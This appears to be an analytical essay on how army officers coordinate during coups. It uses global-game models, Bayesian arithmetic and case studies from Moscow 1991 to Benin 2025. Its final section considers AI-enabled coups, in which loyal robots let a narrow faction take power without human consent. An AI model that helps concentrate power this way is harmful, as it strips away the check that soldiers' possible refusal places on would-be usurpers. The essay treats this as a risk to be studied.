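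Joining a coup is a yes-or-no choice, so the formula doesn't carry over directly, but the effect does, and it can be larger. In the model that Baker and colleagues use, officers share a common estimate of θ before they get their private readings, and this estimate works mathematically like a public signal. Call it z, and let τ be the standard deviation of its error. When b and k are equal, the two conditions for the cutoff combine into

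θ* = Φ(σ(θ* − z)/τ²).

Suppose σ is 0.2 and τ is 0.3, so that each officer's private reading is more accurate than the public signal. If the public signal puts θ at 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. If it puts θ at 0.45, the threshold jumps to about 0.74, and a government with a strength of 0.6 or 0.7, which would have survived before, now falls. The officers' own estimates of θ have barely changed. But each officer now expects slightly more colleagues to join, and knows that they expect the same of him, which leads him to expect still more to join. With a vaguer public signal (τ = 0.6), the same change in the signal raises the threshold only to 0.51.

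A sharper public signal can make the outcome uncertain again. If the public signal is as accurate as the private readings (both errors are 0.2) and puts θ at 0.5, the equation has several solutions. In one, the threshold is about 0.99 and almost every government that officers could overthrow falls, while in another it is about 0.01 and almost none do. As with the ten brigades, either outcome occurs if the officers expect it. The model guarantees a single solution only when σ is at most √(2π) × τ², or about 2.5τ². *Crisis without Collapse* argues that personalised news feeds work against such coordination, because people who see different feeds share fewer public signals.

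A broadcast can therefore help plotters in two ways. It can raise the threshold directly, or it can make both outcomes possible again in an army that would otherwise have stayed loyal. In the second case, the mathematics doesn't determine who will win, and officers' expectations have to depend on something else, such as the rank of the man at the microphone or how the last coup ended. The signal may not even need to contain real information. Morris and Shin cite earlier economics research on "sunspots", signals that have no bearing on the facts but still coordinate people because everyone sees them.

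The same property makes public mistakes harmful, because people follow a wrong public signal more closely than its accuracy justifies. Morris and Shin concluded that publishing more information can leave society worse off. Svensson (2005) objected, in a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, that this happens only in very special circumstances. By Morris and Shin's formula, a slightly more precise public signal does harm only if private information is at least eight times as precise as the public signal. This dispute is about welfare and does not affect the conclusion that people give public signals extra weight.

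### Loyalists have to coordinate too

Like those who might join the coup, loyalists have to guess what others will do, since an officer who defends the government alone may be shot for it. The game so far leaves this out and treats the government's strength as fixed. In *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, Tyson and Smith model two groups: opponents, who may rebel, and adherents, who may support the regime or desert it. The regime survives if its own strength plus the support of its adherents exceeds the share of opponents who rebel.

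They find that public information is even more powerful because loyalists need to coordinate. A report that the army has changed sides encourages opponents to rebel and loyalists to desert, because loyalists then expect more rebels and fewer comrades.

Tyson and Smith also find that both groups respond to public information to the same degree, even if one is much better informed. A well-connected general who sees through a clumsy broadcast still has to take it seriously if he needs to predict what the many provincial majors fooled by it will do. In their model, the least informed people determine how much influence public information has. It also follows that a government can't secure its loyalists by reassuring them in private, because its potential opponents need to hear the reassurance too.

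### Protests as a signal to officers

Crowds can send a public signal to officers without intending to. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson, 2014) models citizens deciding whether to protest and elites deciding whether to attempt a coup against the same leader. Each citizen knows a little about how vulnerable the leader is, and a large protest combines what many citizens know. The elites all see the protest, so they learn something about the leader's weakness and become surer of what other elites will do. Because the protest is public, they overreact to it in Morris and Shin's sense.

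The model also predicts that protests encourage coups more where the media are free, because better-informed citizens protest more accurately, so the size of the crowd reveals more about the leader. According to The Journalist's Resource, Casper and Tyson tested this with international data on protests and coups. They found that protests make coup attempts more likely, and that the change in this effect is almost four times bigger when a country moves from a partly free to a fully free press. They suggest that Muammar Gaddafi was safe from a coup in 2011 partly because Libya had no independent press and almost no social media, so ambitious insiders could learn very little from the protests. But Gaddafi had also stopped recruiting officers on professional criteria after a failed coup in 1975, which could also have protected him.

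The media result is consistent with protests working as signals, but it doesn't isolate the effect of publicity. In the model, a free press makes protests more informative, so officers might respond to the better information even if they didn't care how other officers would react. Protests could also cause coups in other ways. Johnson and Thyne, in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, agree that protests help plotters coordinate, but add that protests also make the regime look illegitimate and make foreign governments less likely to punish the coup's leaders. And these studies explain why plotters launch coups, which is a separate question from whether a crowd wins over undecided soldiers after a coup has begun.

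### What officers learn when a regime survives

A failed coup is also a public signal, but it helps the government. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime survives an attempt, its being fairly strong is common knowledge. Little shows that officers may then never rebel again, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to stay loyal.

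The global game helps to explain why. Suppose b and k are both 1, so the threshold is 0.5, and the government survives a first attempt. Everyone now knows that θ is above 0.5. The officers then grow angrier and b doubles to 2, which raises the threshold to 0.67. Without the earlier attempt, a government with a strength of 0.6 would fall. But the reasoning that led officers to join started with those who thought the government might fall without any help, and after the failed coup no officer thinks that. If everyone expects nobody to join, nobody does, no matter how large b becomes.

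Little's model also has equilibria in which officers attempt coups later on, so it doesn't imply that surviving one coup makes a government safe. It does help explain why new regimes are so vulnerable, since officers have not yet seen them tested. Successful coups tend to hit young regimes, which fits this account, but a simpler explanation is that weak governments fall early and the strong ones remain. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether officers in long-lived regimes overestimate the government's strength, which coup datasets don't record.

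### Fitting the game to real coups

Unusually, Baker and colleagues estimate a global game from the historical record instead of only deriving predictions from it. They assume that plotters attempt a coup in a given country and year whenever the expected benefit b is positive, and that the coup succeeds if θ is below the threshold. In their preferred version, b depends on the year, national income, economic growth, democracy and how long the regime has lasted, while θ depends on population growth and coup-proofing (the measures leaders take to protect themselves from their own armies). They then look for the parameter values that make the actual pattern of coups most likely.

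To estimate σ, the error in private information, they need to know how many people joined each coup, as well as which coups were attempted and which succeeded. No dataset records how many joined, so they use two labels from the Cline Center's register. They treat coups marked as popular as if more than 90% of potential participants had joined, and those marked as conspiratorial as if fewer than 10% had. Of the 839 coups, 559 fall in between, and 55% of those succeeded. They infer σ mainly from apparent mistakes, where many people joined a coup that failed or few joined one that succeeded. With perfect information neither would happen, because people would join only the coups that were going to work.

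The estimate of σ is about 1.02 when the model leaves out country characteristics. When they are included, the typical value reported is 1.75, although the published coefficients for the preferred version imply roughly 0.6 in 1950 and 1.4 in 2021. A σ of 1 equals the standard deviation of regime strength around the level predicted from the country's characteristics. If σ is 1, a participant gives equal weight to his private reading and to what everyone could work out about the country. If it is 1.75, he gives his private reading only about a quarter of the weight.

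If these figures are even roughly right, officers know far less about their government's strength than the formula b/(b + k) assumes, because it applies when private errors are tiny. The formula is then more useful as a benchmark than as a description of real armies. The figures also suggest that public information has a lot of influence. With σ at 1.75 and b equal to k, lowering the shared estimate of θ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.7.

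All the estimates are below 2.51, the limit for a single outcome when τ is 1. This is reassuring for the method, but it isn't evidence that real coups have only one possible outcome, because Baker and colleagues assume a single outcome to estimate the model. Their public information consists of yearly facts about a country, with no data on broadcasts or tanks in the square, so the estimates don't directly measure the effect of signals during a coup.

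Baker and colleagues then use the model to estimate how history might have differed, starting from 398 country-years with coups and complete data. Raising every country's democracy score by one standard deviation reduces the number of coups by about 7%. Raising coup-proofing by the same amount leaves the number of attempts unchanged but produces about 16% more successes. The second result probably has the causation backwards, as they suggest, because leaders in danger tend to take such precautions. The number of attempts stays the same only because the model assumes that plotters ignore the government's strength when deciding whether to act.

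The third experiment makes private information more reliable. The number of successful coups barely rises, from 173 to 173.4, while the number of failed coups that many people joined falls from three to about one. This suggests that better private information helps people avoid joining coups that will fail but has little effect on whether coups succeed.

### How far to trust the model

The measure of participation is the weakest part of the estimates. The "weak" coups are the thwarted conspiracies discussed earlier, so none of them could succeed, whatever officers knew. The Cline Center's variable list defines a popular event as a popular revolt, which describes crowds rather than how many officers joined. Baker and colleagues warn against reading the labels as actual participation rates, but their estimate of σ depends on these labels and changes when they move the cutoffs. When they define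 weak coups as those with under 20% participation and strong coups as those with over 80%, the effect of information reliability is no longer statistically significant.

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, extends the earlier point about coups that nobody launched into a deeper objection. If plotters move as soon as their chances justify the risk, the success rate reflects the odds they will accept and does not measure the strength of the governments they attack. If failure would hurt them as much as success would benefit them, they will act at about a 50% chance, which is close to the rate we observe. If failure would hurt them three times as much, they will wait for 75%. Harsher punishment makes a given coup less likely to succeed in the global game, but on Capozza's account it can raise the success rate of the coups we observe, because plotters wait for better odds. If that is right,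 nobody can recover θ from success rates in the way Baker and colleagues try to.

Capozza also rejects treating A as a head count. In his model, an officer's weight depends on his weapons, his command and how close he is to the seat of power, and extra numbers add nothing. This seems closer to real coups, where a colonel with tanks across the road from the palace matters more than fifty colonels on the border. The basic logic still holds if A measures the share of usable force instead of the share of officers, but officers would then pay most attention to signals about a few key units.

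The model also treats errors in officers' information as accidents, though both sides try to mislead officers. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2026), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, model a state and an opposition leader who can each spend money to shift people's private signals. They find that a regime on the verge of collapse should spend nothing on propaganda, while its opponents keep spending. An officer who understood this would be suspicious of the plotters' claims, but he would also see the government's silence as a sign that it might be close to collapse.

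Laboratory experiments give the theory only limited support. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heinemann, which found limited evidence that people choose as global games predict, and a 2021 study by Helland and colleagues, in which the simpler assumption that people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do often explained behaviour better. This matters most for the prediction of a single outcome, which requires officers to follow the chain of reasoning all the way to the cutoff. Public signals can have extra influence even when officers think only a step or two ahead. In the broadcast example, the colonel's own estimate was 50%, and a single step of thinking about his colleagues brought him halfway to the broadcast's 30%.

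## What have troops in the streets told other soldiers?

In the models, a public signal is a single number, such as an estimate that 45% of officers could bring the government down. A commander who sees tanks outside parliament on television has to work out that number himself. He has to guess what hundreds of other officers have decided from the vehicles, the uniforms and perhaps a face he knows.

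### Capability, consent and commitment

Suppose one brigade of the ten-brigade army appears in the main square. A commander in another brigade might draw three conclusions. The most obvious is capability, because armed men hold the square and removing them would take a fight. The second is consent, meaning that the brigade's commander gave an order and his soldiers obeyed it. The third is commitment, meaning that the participants have accepted the risk of prison or worse if the coup fails.

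Capability is the easiest of these to see, but an undecided soldier learns little from it about what his colleagues will do. He learns more from consent, because it shows that at least one commander has taken a side and still controls his men. Their commitment indicates whether they are likely to hold out if the coup runs into trouble.

When the plotters hold high office, troops may obey them without supporting the coup. Suppose a commander thinks a brigade's officers are equally likely to support or oppose the coup, and the defence minister orders that brigade into the capital. Perhaps 99% of brigades that support the coup would go, but so would 90% of those that oppose it, because the order looks lawful. Seeing the brigade arrive raises the commander's estimate of the chance that it supports the coup from 50% to only 52%. If he learns instead that the brigade has fired on the presidential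 guard, which 60% of supporters and 5% of opponents would do, his estimate rises to 92%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why other officers can see many soldiers obey orders and still be unsure whether they support the coup.

A major who takes his battalion out against orders has already committed a crime, so nobody doubts his commitment, but he has only one battalion. A minister can fill the capital with troops, though those troops have risked nothing. Since coups led by senior officers succeed more often, many weakly committed troops usually seem to help a coup more than a few strongly committed ones.

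Some soldiers on the street do not know they are taking part in a coup. Many of the conscripts arrested in Turkey in July 2016 said their officers had told them they were going on an exercise. The Nation's *Why Turkey’s Coup Failed* describes civilians beating young soldiers on the Bosphorus bridge who had only been following orders. An analyst cited in *Turkey* (Esen and Gumuscu, 2017) said that other low-ranking soldiers took part because of blackmail or other pressure. Soldiers like these make the plotters' force look bigger, but officers cannot count on them once the soldiers find out what they are part of.

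### Why a few units can stand for many

One or two brigades can still persuade an army if nobody opposes them because, like silence after a broadcast, the lack of resistance suggests that other units accept the coup. A commander can infer more from a quiet morning if he expects loyalists to act quickly. Suppose he starts out thinking it equally likely that most of the army accepts or opposes the coup. He puts the chance that the brigades will still be unopposed at noon at 90% if most of the army accepts the coup and 30% if most of it opposes the coup. If they are unopposed at noon, his estimate that the army accepts the coup rises from 50% to 75%. Assuming that a coup the army accepts will succeed, this exceeds the 60% chance of success he needs before he joins.

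If one loyal battalion confronts the plotters before noon, his estimate falls to 12.5%. A single act of resistance therefore changes his estimate more than a quiet morning does, which may be why both sides emphasize small incidents so heavily.

But a careful commander would discount the quiet morning, because he knows loyalists are also waiting to see what happens. If he thinks there is a 70% chance that an army opposed to the coup would still have done nothing by noon, the same silence raises his estimate only to 56%, and he stays loyal. Silence therefore helps plotters most when officers forget how many of their colleagues are just waiting.

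Journalists can add to the effect. Singh told On the Media that reporters often say "the military" has taken over when one faction is fighting another, and that this wording is part of the plotters' spin. He also said that parliament buildings have no tactical value in a coup. Plotters occupy them as symbols, much as they might replace the flag. An officer who sees soldiers there learns little about their strength, but does learn that nobody has stopped them from taking a closely watched building.

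### Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 began with more visible obedience from troops than most. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, belonged to an eight-man committee that had detained Gorbachev in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. On 19 August he ordered troops into Moscow, and tanks from the Taman and Kantemir divisions arrived that morning. The committee's opponents gathered around Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, in the Russian parliament building, the White House.

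The generals went along at first. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), a US National Defense University study, finds no evidence that anyone refused when Yazov briefed the high command on 18 August. Two days later, senior officers met KGB officials to plan an assault on the White House, and again nobody refused. Pavel Grachev, the commander of the airborne forces, later testified that he thought the idea dubious but kept quiet.

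This resembles Davidson's example of a room where no commander objects, but here the silence did not turn into real agreement. Grachev and the head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, were privately promising Yeltsin's side that they would defy an order to attack. The officers who saw their colleagues stay silent in the room could not know what they said on the telephone afterwards.

Witnesses disagree about whether the troops in Moscow in 1991 had ammunition. The journalist Pavel Felgenhauer, who was at the White House, writes in The Moscow Times' *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995* that the tanks there had no ammunition and that the soldiers' guns were not loaded. But a recollection published by Chatham House (2011) describes nervous conscripts telling people that they had live ammunition and were prepared to use it. Different units may have had different supplies, or the conscripts may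 have been bluffing, and onlookers could not tell from the outside whether a tank was armed.

Professional soldiers were less impressed than civilians. Felgenhauer puts the force at no more than 20,000 men, including fewer than 10,000 from the regular army, with over 100 tanks. In 1989 China had sent more than 100,000 soldiers into Beijing, which he says was the smaller city. The army's chief of staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, later told Felgenhauer that he had asked the officers in charge of martial law what forces they had, then advised them to go home and take a nap. Kolesnikov had good reason to tell that story after the coup failed, but the curfew went unenforced and the city police stayed neutral, so his assessment was probably sound.

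The troops' commitment was weaker still, partly because of recent history. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) recalls that the commander who broke up a peaceful demonstration in Tbilisi in 1989, on the Kremlin's orders, became the scapegoat. Alexander Lebed, a paratroop commander at the time, said that from 1988 he never received a written order to deploy troops against civilians, only phone calls. An officer who remembered this could drive to Moscow fairly safely, since he was obeying his minister, but he might have to take the blame alone if he fired on a crowd.

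The National Defense University study likewise reports that commanders at all levels were willing to deploy their forces but balked at using them against people who resisted. Yazov's tanks had shown that soldiers would obey an order to deploy. People in Moscow were waiting to learn whether the soldiers would also obey an order to attack, and each hour without an assault gave them more reason to doubt it.

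Yeltsin's supporters also made it look as if some of the troops had joined them. A crowd stopped a column of tanks near the White House, and the crews did nothing when Yeltsin climbed onto one and called on Russians to defy the coup. His men then persuaded a major, Sergei Yevdokimov, to move six unarmed tanks close to the building. The tanks would have been almost useless in a fight, but officers inside the White House began phoning friends in the army to say that part of the Taman division had changed sides. Felgenhauer says this spread panic in the Defence Ministry.

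Only a few troops went over to Yeltsin, according to the National Defense University study, but exaggerated accounts lasted well beyond the coup. For example, a paper by the nonviolence researcher Brian Martin repeats a magazine's report that whole regiments had sided with the reformers. The paper also describes the committee's televised press conference, where the hands of its figurehead, Gennady Yanayev, were shaking. Viewers could infer that the plotters doubted they would win.

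Singh concludes that this misinformation campaign defeated the junta. As Orbach summarises the argument, Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters were old men whose own soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to believe their troops would disobey, and called off the assault. The National Defense University study gives more credit to the crowd. Yazov ordered the troops to halt on the night of 20 August after hearing how many people surrounded the White House, where an attack would have meant a massacre and perhaps civil war.

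The two explanations fit together fairly well, because a large crowd makes an order to attack harder to obey. We know less about who refused such an order. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later* says the coup collapsed when the KGB's Alpha commando unit refused to storm the building. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare are more cautious about a related order, to arrest Yeltsin. They say that a KGB unit either failed to arrest him or ignored the order, and that this claim surfaced only after the event. Such late claims are hard to trust, because anyone who hesitated during a failed coup has an incentive to say afterward that he refused.

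Leningrad's military commander, Viktor Samsonov, changed his public position as the coup's chances fell. On 19 August he announced the state of emergency on local radio and television. By the early hours of 21 August, when the coup was plainly failing, he had declared himself neutral. Even a commander who appears in public may have committed himself to very little if he can still say that he was following orders.

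### Troops without a visible leader

The rebels in Ivory Coast had no such authority to rely on. On the night of 7 January 2001, dissident soldiers attacked the presidential residence and the state broadcasting stations in Abidjan. They took the stations and announced that the country had undergone "another change". Government forces soon drove them out, and ministers said on the same stations that the coup had failed. At least six people died, and the authorities arrested about forty soldiers.

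The rebels' broadcast was a public signal, but listeners could safely infer from it only that some armed men had reached a studio. The announcement was a few words long and gave other soldiers no reason to think that the army had agreed to anything. When ministers then spoke from the same building, everyone who had heard the rebels could also hear that the government had retaken the stations. Using a famous place for a display carries the risk that losing it will be just as public.

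The Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó showed even fewer soldiers when he called for an uprising against Nicolás Maduro on 30 April 2019. In a video he posted at dawn, he stood in front of men in helmets and green fatigues, with armoured vehicles behind them. Singh said in GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed* that seeing low-ranking soldiers in the background did not let viewers know who was supporting Guaidó, but that generals at his side would have had a very different impact.

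The video also did not reach the people it needed to at the right time. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh observed that a unit commander could not know how many other officers had seen a tweet, and that following Guaidó's account would mark an officer as a traitor. The attempt failed even though Maduro stayed silent for the next twelve hours, which Singh thought made him look weak.

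International outlets drew a different conclusion and described a widespread military uprising, although The Nation reported that Guaidó had no more than a few dozen soldiers. Foreign editors had little to go on except the picture, but Venezuelan officers could call nearby barracks to check whether troops there had joined.

In Turkey in 2016, the plotters had far more force to display. At about 10 p.m. on 15 July, fighter jets flew over Ankara and tanks blocked the bridges between the two halves of Istanbul. Turks had seen the armed forces intervene successfully in 1960, 1971, 1980 and 1997. To people nostalgic for that era, the military seemed for a few hours to be acting as it had then, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Turkey Has Had Lots of Coups*. The plotters encouraged this impression. Esen and Gumuscu write that they reportedly phoned two opposition parties from the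 chief of the general staff's office to say that the order had come through the chain of command.

It had not, and the chief, Hulusi Akar, was a prisoner at an air base. The prime minister called the operation an insurrection on live television at about 11 p.m., and soon after midnight Erdoğan said that a minority within the armed forces was behind it. Nobody on the plotters' side came forward to contradict him. Viewers now had a reason to see the same tanks as the work of a faction.

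Some of the tanks never appeared. Thousands of people blocked the gate of the Mamak base in Ankara, and local authorities in Istanbul used some 6,000 trucks and earthmovers as barricades. When the plotters bombed parliament and soldiers shot civilians, they clearly proved their commitment, but they also showed everyone that they were meeting resistance, so such acts by a few can be evidence against a consensus.

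The dead were 173 civilians, 62 police officers, 36 soldiers on the plotters' side and only five soldiers who opposed the coup. The police and the public seem to have done most of the dangerous resisting, while much of the army did nothing decisive for either side. Esen and Gumuscu think the crowds may have persuaded many cautious officers not to join. That is plausible, but the top commanders had also refused their support, and because both causes worked on the same night, their effects are hard to separate.

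The arrests that followed make the plot look much larger. The government arrested 151 of the country's 358 generals and admirals, or 42%. If all of them had been involved, the plotters would have been a large faction. But Erdoğan described the coup attempt as a gift from God and used it to purge his opponents, so the figure partly reflects whom he distrusted. A general who secretly supported the plot also sent no signal to the fence-sitters, because they didn't know to count him.

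### When lawful commanders send the troops

On 26 June 2024 Bolivia's army commander, Juan José Zúñiga, whom President Luis Arce was removing from his post, openly led soldiers and armoured vehicles into the square outside the presidential palace in La Paz. One vehicle rammed the palace door. Zúñiga told reporters that the heads of all three armed services had come to express their dismay, and the navy's commander had joined him. By Singh's account, the attempt should have had a good chance of success, because a well-known general with troops behind him was claiming that the military's leaders agreed.

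The coup attempt lasted about three hours. Arce confronted Zúñiga in the palace on camera and ordered him to withdraw. He then swore in new heads of the army, navy and air force. The new army commander told the soldiers to return to barracks, and they did. Relatives of some of the soldiers police later arrested said the soldiers had only followed orders. The soldiers had obeyed whoever held the office of army commander.

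When he was arrested, Zúñiga claimed that Arce had asked him to stage the coup attempt to improve Arce's popularity, which Arce denied. Someone watching that afternoon could not have ruled out that it was staged just by looking at the armoured vehicles.

South Korea's case was a self-coup, but soldiers there faced a similar problem. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. Special forces landed by helicopter at the National Assembly and broke windows to get in, while parliamentary staff held them off with furniture and fire extinguishers. Lawmakers climbed fences to reach the chamber. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to demand an end to martial law. The troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted the order before dawn.

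Here the soldiers' arrival was even weaker evidence of support than it had been in Moscow, because the order came from the elected commander-in-chief. Their behavior after they arrived was more informative. Millions of people watched heavily armed special forces fail to get past office staff, and could reasonably infer that the soldiers did not want to hurt anyone. The head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-geun, later testified that Yoon had called and told him to drag lawmakers out, and that he had not done so. Yoon has disputed this. Even without knowing about the call, a watching officer could see that the troops were holding back.

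### Niger, Madagascar and Benin

The Nigerien coup of July 2023 began when the president's own guard captured him, which could easily have looked like a private quarrel inside the palace. That night a colonel, with nine other uniformed men around him, read a statement on state television in the name of the country's defence and security forces. The next day the army command announced that it supported the move, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed between the forces.

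The guard had shown capability by holding the president, and commitment by risking severe punishment. At first they lacked the army's consent. The generals gave it in their statement, citing the same reason that Singh had heard from Ghanaian officers. President Bazoum refused to resign, and his foreign minister called for resistance, but no large unit acted on the call.

Madagascar's coup of October 2025 built up over several days. Young people had been protesting since late September about water and power cuts. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and administration, said publicly that they would refuse to shoot protesters and urged other forces to do the same. They then went with the crowd to the main protest square in the capital, Antananarivo.

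Other officers had reason to believe the CAPSAT soldiers who announced on video that they would disobey orders. The soldiers had exposed themselves to punishment, and they could not say later that they had misunderstood the exercise. CAPSAT had also helped to bring President Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009, so its change of side was hard to dismiss. The next day the unit named a new chief of the armed forces, and the armed forces minister publicly endorsed him. Officers sympathetic to the protests took over the gendarmerie. Rajoelina left the country, and on 14 October CAPSAT's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, announced that the military was taking power.

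Each step let the remaining officers see that somebody else had joined. That fits the account of coups as coordination, but the case could also fit the accounts of coups as battles or elections, because the crowds were large, the government was unpopular, and by the end few armed men were willing to defend it.

Benin's plotters did some of the same things two months later and failed. On 7 December 2025 at least eight soldiers appeared on state television and announced that they had removed President Patrice Talon. They named a leader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, unlike the Turkish plotters, whose statement was weakened by its anonymity. But no senior general appeared with them, and they did not capture Talon. Loyal troops fought back, Nigeria sent fighter jets and soldiers to help, and Talon appeared on television that evening.

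Foreign aircraft make the Benin case harder to interpret. Commanders may have stayed loyal because the broadcast did not convince them, or because they expected Nigeria to intervene. In the second case, they would still have been acting on expectations, but about a neighbour's air force more than about what other officers wanted.

### What separated the convincing displays from the rest

A government figure or rival leader contradicted the plotters in all nine cases, so contradiction alone does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Nor does the amount of armour, since the Soviet and Turkish plotters had tanks in their largest cities and lost, while Niger's plotters won largely from inside a presidential compound.

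The clearest difference is whether commanders who did not have to obey the plotters chose to side with them. Yazov's generals and Yoon's special forces were following a superior, so their presence showed little about what they would do if they had a choice. Niger's army command did not have to obey the head of the presidential guard, and Madagascar's gendarmes did not have to obey a colonel from CAPSAT, so their support was a choice.

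| | Who appeared in front | Who joined from outside the plotters' chain of command | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Senior ministers | Nobody of note | Failed |
| Ivory Coast, 2001 | Unnamed soldiers | Nobody of note | Failed |
| Turkey, 2016 | Nobody; a newsreader read the statement | Nobody of note | Failed |
| Venezuela, 2019 | A civilian with low-ranking soldiers | The intelligence chief, by open letter | Failed |
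| Niger, 2023 | A colonel and nine others | The army command | Succeeded |
| Bolivia, 2024 | The army commander | The navy commander, for a few hours | Failed |
| South Korea, 2024 | The president | Nobody of note | Failed |
| Madagascar, 2025 | A colonel and his unit | Gendarmerie officers and the armed forces minister | Succeeded |
| Benin, 2025 | A lieutenant colonel's men | Nobody of note | Failed |

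The pattern has exceptions. Bolivia's navy commander and Venezuela's intelligence chief both broke with their presidents, but neither brought enough of his colleagues with him. So outside support was present in both successes and in two of the seven failures. Even if it had nothing to do with the outcome, there would be a one-in-six chance of both successes being among the four cases that had it. Anyone who tried five such unrelated features would have a 60% chance of finding at least one that fitted as well by luck.

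The comparison is also partly circular. When an army command sides with the plotters, the coup has already gone a long way towards succeeding, so the command's support is partly the result we want to explain. It is more useful to ask what persuaded the command. In Niger, the command mentioned the danger of bloodshed in its statement and did not mention the strength of anyone's display. The cases are also a poor sample. Only two of the nine attempts succeeded, well below the usual rate of about one in two, because dramatic failures attract more study than quiet takeovers.

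For most of these coups, we know what officers could see and what they did, but we have to guess what they were thinking. The Moscow generals described their thinking only after they knew who had won. Trials in Turkey and South Korea may provide better evidence, because investigators recovered messages that some officers sent while the outcome was still uncertain.

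## Would robots in the streets send the same message?

In Niger and Madagascar, officers who did not have to obey the plotters chose to join them, and their colleagues could see that they had. A column of robots in the capital might involve no such choice. When five army units occupy a city under five commanders, at least five people have decided to take part. One person who controls enough machines can fill the same streets by himself, which shows how much force he has without showing that anyone else has agreed to take part.

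No published study appears to test what officers would infer from a robotic force during a coup. Work on AI and coups mostly discusses what plotters could do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), for example, contrasts traditional coups, which need many human conspirators, with coups that a small group could carry out using advanced AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that loyal machines could remove the need for human supporters. If that is right, officers who know it should treat robots as weaker evidence of support than soldiers. This is an inference, and the probabilities below are invented to illustrate it.

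### Counting decisions

Suppose an officer hears that a coup has begun. He thinks there is a 20% chance that it has broad support in the armed forces and an 80% chance that a narrow faction backs it. He also thinks any given unit has an 80% chance of turning out for the plotters if support is broad and a 20% chance if it is narrow. Then he sees five units in the capital.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. His starting odds of broad support are 1 to 4. A unit is four times as likely to turn out if support is broad than if it isn't (0.8/0.2), so each one he sees multiplies the odds by four. Five units raise the odds to 256 to 1, which takes his belief in broad support from 20% to 99.6%.

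This assumes that the five commanders decided separately. If one decision moved all five units, he can multiply his odds by four only once, and his belief rises to 50%. If a narrow faction could deploy the robots as reliably as a broad coalition could, seeing them gives him no evidence about support, and his belief stays at 20%.

| What put the five units on the street | Belief in broad support |
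|---|---|
| Five separate decisions | 99.6% |
| Three separate decisions | 94% |
| Two separate decisions | 80% |
| One decision | 50% |
| Machines that either kind of plotter could field equally easily | 20% |

The commander in the earlier example joins only if he thinks the coup has at least a 60% chance of success. If broad coups always succeed and narrow ones always fail, he stays loyal after seeing one decision and joins after seeing two.

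In practice he may not know how many people control the units. Suppose he is 90% sure that the five units answer to five commanders, and thinks there is a 10% chance that one person controls them all. His belief in broad support then rises only to 82%. This is because, with only narrow support, five separate commanders would all send out their units about once in 3,000 times, while a single controller would send out all five one time in five. Seeing all five units also raises his estimate of the chance of common control from 10% to 35%.

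The same arithmetic applies to robots and to human brigades that all follow one minister's order, like those Yazov sent into Moscow in 1991.

### What soldiers add by obeying

Even when one general gives the order, other people have to carry it out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that security forces can refuse orders, as organisations and as individuals, and that automation weakens this check on governments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that a human operator can control only one drone and may refuse an unethical order.

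These chances to refuse make turnout informative. Suppose 20 company commanders receive the same order, and each would obey with probability 99% if support for the coup is broad and 90% if it is narrow. If all 20 appear, the officer's belief in broad support rises from 20% to 63%. If 19 appear and one refuses, it falls to 13%. Real company commanders watch each other, so their choices are not fully independent and the rise would be smaller. Still, plotters who use soldiers risk a visible refusal, so a full turnout is some evidence of broad support. It provides no such evidence when the plotters use machines that cannot refuse.

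*Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) argues that dictators have always had to keep the people who do their violence satisfied, because people are corruptible and fickle, but that autonomous weapons don't have to be kept satisfied. The article is about rulers holding on to power and doesn't discuss what onlookers infer. But soldiers' fickleness also makes their presence informative, since somebody must have persuaded, paid, frightened or deceived them, while a machine's presence may show only that somebody could switch it on.

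Engineers could try to build robots that refuse some orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that avoiding nuclear war has depended on human control, and asks whether military AI can leave the same room for disobedience. Even if it can, a thousand robots running the same software would probably all make the same decision, so their turnout would reflect only one judgement. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers. If robots from three providers all turned out, and nobody had tampered with them, an officer might count three judgements.

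Officers can also learn less from inaction when the army is robotic. In the earlier example, a quiet morning raised a commander's confidence that the army accepted the coup from 50% to 75%. Davidson told Filan that plotters might need only 10% of a robotic army if the other 90% default to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis. A commander who knows about that default would stay at 50%, because the robots would be idle whether or not the army accepted the coup. Their idleness still helps the plotters, who face less resistance.

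### Would officers notice the difference?

So far the officer has counted decisions correctly, but laboratory evidence suggests that many people would not. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), 240 Americans read made-up news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article, while a third group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article. On a 100-point scale, the group with four experts was 15 points more confident in the economy than the third group. The group with one expert was 13 points more confident than the third group, even though it remembered well whom the articles had cited. By analogy, an officer could know that five robotic columns share a controller and still feel that he has seen five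 units.

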